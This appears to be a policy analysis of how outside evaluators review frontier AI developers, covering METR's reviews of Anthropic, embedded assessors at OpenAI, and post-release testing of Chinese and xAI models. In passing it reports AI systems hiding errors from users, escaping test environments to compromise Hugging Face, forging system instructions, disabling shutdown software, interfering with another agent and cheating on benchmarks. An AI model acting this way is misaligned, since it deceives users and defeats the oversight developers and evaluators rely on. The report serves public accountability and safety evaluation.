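METR's harshest criticism concerned automated research. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

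METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several flaws in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Employees could see from the title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level, which may have encouraged reassuring replies. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so if all 16 had privately thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen it and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

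Anthropic also disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR asked Anthropic to correct the result and expected it to do so. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI progress could speed up enormously before models could do that, for example if they did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

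METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field. This reasoning is sound, but the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, which shows how little such a review can contribute to a release decision.

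METR did not review the same report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to compare risks in those fields. Judging those risks takes a specialist such as SecureBio.

### From a light review to eleven weeks of access

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because its newer models had misled people and evaded restrictions in tests, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

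Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment using only the internal report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for evaluators. A reviewer who only reads a report can find gaps in its reasoning but will rarely find a false premise. In 2025, METR had to ask follow-up questions to discover that Anthropic had been wrong about the pressure on the chain of thought.

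The November review went much deeper. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August report used an updated threshold for automated research, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.) This threshold covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had found missing in May, though Anthropic may have updated it for other reasons. Anthropic did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to check. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal test scores and data about training, and interviewed the people who build the models.

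In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time its models crossed it, so a delay in determining whether they had done so could delay those safeguards. METR published its conclusions almost four months after 15 July.

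METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of this speed-up to AI. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

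The terms had improved since the spring, when Anthropic could veto a whole review. In November it could remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered. Yet readers could check less of the evidence than before. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it, so outside readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

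### One review of four companies

METR used a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR also ran its own tests. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The report concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

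The companies could withhold or anonymise their information, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. The assessment covered each company's whole use of AI at a given time, rather than one model before its release, so METR can repeat it whether or not a new product is due, and tentatively planned to do so in late 2026.

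METR openly described the concessions it made to get the companies to take part. A company could withdraw without the public knowing at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment.

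The companies' right to leave silently could have distorted the result, because a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to leave. All four stayed long enough to appear in the report. If a future edition covers only three companies, readers may not be able to find out why.

### If a developer wanted to cheat

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Its reviews of Anthropic's reports have the same weakness. They work well only if the company mostly tells the truth. A dishonest developer could give false answers to the checklist, leave out an experiment that went badly, or steer the reviewers towards loyal staff. METR could compare the company's claims with its own tests and with public experience of the model, but it could not check everything this way. For example, it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the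 five survey participants.

A developer could also stop asking for reviews. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Employees are probably the best protection against deliberate deception, because a company would have to mislead them too or persuade them to keep quiet. METR was therefore right to ask that staff be able to read the checklist answers. This safeguard would work better if METR interviewed many people instead of one and chose them itself.

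## Evaluators embedded inside the company

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the developer, usually in its offices and with access to its systems, documents and staff. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went furthest when METR could interview staff and study internal data, and embedding gives outsiders that kind of access for weeks or longer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the practice in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Several of them work at GovAI, which researches AI governance.

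### What evaluators can see from inside

A remote tester can find out how a model behaves in a test, but not what would happen if it behaved that way while working for the developer. Suppose a coding agent deletes the evidence of its own mistake. The company will notice only if a monitor covers that agent and flags the deletion, and the alert reaches a person who acts on it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check each of these steps, which requires access to the live monitoring system and to records of how staff handled earlier alerts. They also want evaluators to examine which permissions internal agents have and whether the agents can get around them.

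Training records are just as hard to study from outside. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but could not tell when the behaviour started or what encouraged it. An evaluator with access to intermediate checkpoints can compare the model before and after the change and look up which behaviour earned high rewards in between.

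The training data also help to interpret good results. John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down, which a model may pass because it accepts shutdown in general or because its developer trained it to do well on that test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports his argument that outsiders need employee-level access to tell the difference.

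Embedded evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. However, they can use sensitive systems on the company's own machines, which is safer than sending copies elsewhere. To limit leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers vet and supervise evaluators, restrict what they take off site and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor.

Developers may also fear what evaluators will find. California sued OpenAI around the time the company announced its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit may hesitate to let outsiders compile a record of its failures.

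### The early engagements

METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 were the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The second followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's service. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved.

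The investigators reported serious limits on their access. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident also produced so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The most damaging of these limits was probably that METR and Redwood could not query the model, so they could not rerun it with changed evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They could read the agents' written reasons but had little way to test whether those were the real ones.

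The third engagement was METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. All three engagements were short, involved few people, and covered a single system or event each. They showed that a developer can let outsiders in without serious harm, but were too limited to establish how well either company manages its risks as a whole.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

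In private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time.

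Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open that it accurately described some. OpenAI said it was asking only for the removal of confidential information, not for approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some evaluators, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR.

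### The two arrangements side by side

The table compares the terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October with the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November. The Anthropic column relies on Reuters and on UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Most of the OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
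|---|---|---|
| Organisations | METR, with others on lower tiers | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Duration | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; unclear for METR and Goodfire |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate task for each assessor, mostly on alignment |
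| Staff they may talk to | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions, and whatever OpenAI withholds for security, secrecy or technical reasons |
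| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish its own conclusions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; OpenAI generally offers to pay its assessors |

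METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic asks its staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risk.

The right to redact may still matter in practice. If Anthropic removes as much evidence from METR's later reports as it did from the November review, the public won't be able to check METR's independent verdict.

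### Anthropic's three tiers

METR is so far the only organisation with this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators:

1. On the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
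3. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those on the middle tier.

SecureBio, which is on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Since METR does not review that field, Anthropic can block publication by the outside reviewer best placed to assess one of the gravest dangers. This falls short of Amodei's promise, which was not limited to one favoured evaluator.

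Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. That is a weaker explanation for putting SecureBio in the lowest tier than it would be for a newcomer, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

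### Six people for a whole company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also having to design their own evaluations. Some work will go unreviewed, and readers may mistake a clean report on part of the company for one on all of it.

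Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and methods developed over decades. Bank examiners also work for a public authority and cannot be sent away by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

METR's November review cast doubt on Anthropic's own view of how close its models were to automating research, which suggests that a small team can still achieve a lot. But the review examined a single question. Six people can probably answer a few questions of that size in a year and will have to choose which ones, so the problems they report deserve more trust than any general statement that they saw nothing wrong.

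### Accenture and Faculty

In September, before choosing METR, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The planned tasks include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could examine or how Faculty would report its findings.

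Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture, has an interest in selling.

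This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators should be independent of the developer and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. Anthropic may distinguish between funding an organisation and paying it for a service, but the joint business group would remain a concern. Faculty could still do useful work, since a serious flaw matters whoever reports it, but a favourable verdict from Faculty would carry much less weight than one from METR.

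### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations and negotiated separate terms with each.

Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. It will test whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later versions, and OpenAI has broken this down into four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
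- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three. It gets relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning records that include rewards and any available reasoning, and intermediate checkpoints it can query. OpenAI may withhold information on certain grounds, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

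The agreed limits affect some claims more than others. Apollo would refute the third claim by finding one clear attempt at subversion during internal use, but finding none would support the claim only for the models and periods it could examine.

METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run, and it can sample checkpoints and read records of training, evaluations and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but not yet on its scope.

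Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough and broad enough. Its first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks that covers more models and examines how test results influence release decisions.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the internal computations of models during training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. They report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and the description fits. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but informing the public about their safety is not its main job.

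### Talking to OpenAI's staff

The rules on contact with employees have drawn the sharpest criticism. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would first have to identify themselves to OpenAI.

Apollo also can't publish what approved employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule sensibly keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. But some of what employees know won't be in the records, and OpenAI decides whether that information can count as evidence.

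Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employee interviews "help you find your blind spots." She noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Embedding was supposed to give assessors access to these discussions, which remote testers have always missed.

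OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the programme, writing that it gave assessors deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list.

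Apollo wants more access than the pilot gave. It argues that a fully independent evaluation needs employee-level access, because the evaluation should work even if a developer tries to hide unfavourable information. But it called the pilot an ambitious first step, and it considers OpenAI's agreement to let the limits be described publicly an essential part of the deal.

A reasonable argument for narrow tasks is that a team that spends four months on four claims may reach firmer conclusions than one that examines a whole company. But this doesn't justify a list of approved employees, because Apollo could stick to its four claims and still choose whom to ask about them. OpenAI has clearly not provided the access to staff that Altman promised.

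Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The second Transluce assessment would touch on this if it goes ahead. He pointed out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He still welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked good partners.

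### The three dismissed researchers

Some weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

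OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was about to finalise its contracts with them. It finalised the contracts in November.

Both explanations could be true. An employee can break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether that happened without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what the rules permitted.

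Who is right matters less for evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but staff plausibly became more careful after three colleagues lost their jobs. Evaluators rely on employees to mention problems nobody thought to ask about, and frightened employees volunteer less. OpenAI could counter this by stating plainly what its staff may tell an embedded assessor.

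Balesni also wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and wrote that nobody had a good answer. When OpenAI published its terms, Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI says these are the first assessments of a longer programme.

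### How the terms compare with proposed standards

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should refuse only for a specific reason and tell them what it is.

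They want the assessments to be continuous, because models and safeguards change quickly, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Regular reviews of flexible length would do as a temporary substitute. They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and keep control of its content. The developer could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

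The table checks both arrangements against these recommendations and against the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence.

| Standard | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, agent permissions and alignment (GovAI) | The scope is broad enough for all three | Alignment, and part of monitoring; no assessor has permissions as its main task |
| Access like a comparable employee's (GovAI) | Largely met | Not met |
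| Continuous assessment (GovAI) | Promised | Not met; pilots with possible follow-ups |
| Detailed report every quarter (GovAI) | No known schedule | Two reports from Apollo; no known schedule for the others |
| Editorial control (both) | Met, apart from redactions | Partly met |
| No other significant business (Forum) | Met, as far as is known | Unclear for Goodfire; Apollo sells a monitoring tool to AI developers |
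| No reward tied to findings (Forum) | Met | Met, if OpenAI's usual payment terms apply |
| No ownership or control by developers (Forum) | Met | Goodfire has Anthropic as an investor |

METR's place at Anthropic satisfies most of these standards, while Faculty's fails the condition on other business and SecureBio's fails the condition on editorial control. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is unusual because Goodfire is working for OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. The stake is unlikely to make Goodfire lenient towards OpenAI, though OpenAI might hesitate to show it everything. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined.

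Charnock and colleagues also want each developer to make a senior employee responsible for responding to critical reports and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. They propose that serious unresolved problems go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as a last resort to a government agency. It is unclear whether either company has agreed to respond publicly in this way. Without such a commitment, a developer could give evaluators excellent access and let them publish everything, but still ignore their findings.

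METR published its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. In it, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's rules for Apollo do not meet the request for private interviews, at least for employees OpenAI has not approved.

### First findings and other developers

By 23 November, METR had published nothing that it labelled as a result of the October arrangement. Its review of automated research at Anthropic appeared on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, and drew on 11 weeks of access, so at least eight of those weeks came before the announcement. The review shows what deep access can achieve but provides little evidence about whether the new terms work. OpenAI's assessors had only just signed their agreements.

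As far as is known, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had not publicly named an embedded evaluator by then. Google and Meta came closest when they opened internal models to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Executives of Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, but its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR quotes it, does not require companies to embed that evaluator.

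Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedding. METR says xAI has also given it access and tokens, but METR's list of published model evaluations includes no xAI models. Microsoft is not among the six companies that signed the accord, so its only known step towards embedding is Nadella's public support.

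## Developers that test little before release

Evaluators can work inside a company only if it invites them. Several developers of widely used models publish few safety tests or none, so outsiders mostly examine those models after release. These developers include xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi in China.

### What the developers have published

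For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute searched developers' model cards and technical reports for test results available by 3 June. The index did not cover Moonshot or Xiaomi. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 for accounts of AI agents misbehaving. The table combines these findings with xAI's model card for Grok 4.20.

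| Developer | Models | Dangerous-capability results | Alignment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | Biology, chemistry and hacking; none found on AI research | Tests of deception and flattery |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None found | No tests found, but an account of misbehaving agents |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max and Qwen3.8 | None found for 3.5 Max | None found for 3.5 Max; one test of Qwen3.8 |
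| Z.ai | GLM-5 | One hacking score, not part of a risk assessment | No tests found, but an account of misbehaving agents |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Unclear | An account of crashes during training |
| Xiaomi | 2026 models | Unclear | An account of misbehaving agents |
| Mistral | Large 3 | None found | None found |

xAI published the most. It reported that Grok 4.1 performed about as well as Grok 4 on biology and well below human experts on hacking, and that deception and manipulation had both increased. But it assigned the model no risk level, so readers can't tell how large an increase would have delayed the release.

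In its list of companies' progress, the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but the institute's detailed record shows no alignment result for Qwen 3.5 Max. The praise may refer to a different model or document.

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all released newer models since the institute finished its search, and may have published more about them.

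### Not tested or not published

An entry of "none found" in the table may mean that the developer ran no tests or that it kept the results private. Z.ai gave the most direct answer, telling the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release. It also said it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations. This implies that Z.ai ran tests in-house, but it published no details of them.

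Chinese developers must have run some tests, because national rules require security assessments before launch. But the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a developer could pass its assessment without testing whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. Colville writes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests.

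The technical papers show that developers do monitor their agents. DeepSeek reported that a model got around a block on its access to the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. DeepSeek was candid in publishing this, but an incident that staff happen to notice during training doesn't show how often the model behaves this way. Measuring that requires a planned test with a known number of attempts.

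Moonshot was more selective in what it reported. It wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, but did not mention that the model tends to leave its test environment in search of answers. Frontier Security, an American start-up, found this tendency in August 2026, when it tested K3 in a misconfigured environment that could reach selected websites and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may have known about the tendency and left it out, or may never have looked for it.

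Developers do not always choose whether to publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed the list and announced that future findings would go to state databases.

### Testing without the developer's help

Outsiders can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. They need no permission and sign no confidentiality agreement, and the developer can't see their questions or change the model during the test. They can also train it further to remove its refusals or bring out hidden skills. Outsiders can get this kind of access to a closed model only if its developer, such as Microsoft or OpenAI, grants it.

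CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. The model's score on a science test matched the one DeepSeek had published, which ruled out a faulty installation as a cause of weak results. For tasks that required action, CAISI connected the model to a standard agent program. It estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months in overall capability.

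CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time.

Outsiders can test Grok only through xAI's interface and may have little time to do so before release. On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Grok 4.8 was still in reinforcement learning and that he planned a limited rollout later that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. That schedule would have given external evaluators at most a few days with the finished model before its first users got it.

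### Measuring the gap in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically skilled novice to work for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In the second, each model had ten runs at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute had also given to Claude Mythos Preview.

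The same month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds results from ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model scores points as it gets closer to a working attack.

| Model | Short tasks | Network attack | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
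| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Step 11 on average; level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | Step 17 on average; one full success in 10 | 32% |

UK AISI concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack test, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

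The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. In particular, it did not retrain them for hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss and a serious attacker could also do.

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, which reached step 28.5 of the network attack on average. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Still, K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

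Other testers have ranked Chinese models higher. A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI hacking tests, built practice websites with 14 hidden flaws each and used different models to run its attack system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best closed model found 86%, a difference of one flaw out of 14. A Security tested no Anthropic models, and safeguards may have held back some of the closed ones. The result therefore doesn't contradict the institutes' finding that Chinese models trail the frontier, but it suggests the gap can be small or absent for routine attacks.

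### Tests of safeguards and behaviour

CAISI also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2. The model helped develop attacks on software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. It seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI pointed out that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, UK AISI needed only a few more attempts to get it to comply.

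The most detailed public test by a Chinese group was of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on the model in October 2026. Fangcun used the public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

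In one evaluation, Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. This suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task and did not have a fixed aim of staying switched on. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, but often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, which weakens the evidence.

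The Straits Times calls the report unusual for a Chinese group assessing a Chinese model. Chinese developers also test each other's models. In September an Alibaba team compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers. Qwen3.8 also tried. The team did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, and it had a commercial reason to make a competitor look worse.

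In December 2026 Gray Swan, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, began publishing comparisons of many developers' models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. More testing does not guarantee a better-behaved model, because the developer still has to fix the problems that testing reveals. Google DeepMind publishes far more tests than xAI, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

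### What a late test cannot do

Outsiders who test a published model can't delay its release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait.

If testers find that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can add filters, ban users or withdraw it. UK AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights, because people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

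A government can still discourage use through purchasing rules, although attackers have no reason to follow them. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have built from DeepSeek's.

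Late testing also leaves the training unexamined. An outsider with the weights can study all of the model's parameters, but can't see which behaviour was rewarded or what the agents did during training. People who tested the finished DeepSeek model could not have learned that an agent had tried to forge system instructions inside the company, which is publicly known only because DeepSeek chose to report it.

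Late testing can warn people. If open models reach today's frontier in 4 to 7 months, companies have about that long to strengthen their defences before attackers can use similar skills without safeguards. That warning depends on someone having tested the closed models first. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a rough idea of what to expect from Chinese open-weight models later in the year. That is not a reliable forecast, though, and the institute cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps in ability.

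### Testing a rival country's models

CAISI has a political interest in these results because it is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. When it first evaluated DeepSeek's models, CAISI led with the finding that they lagged behind American ones "in performance, cost, security and adoption". Cost and adoption matter to customers choosing a product, but have little to do with safety.

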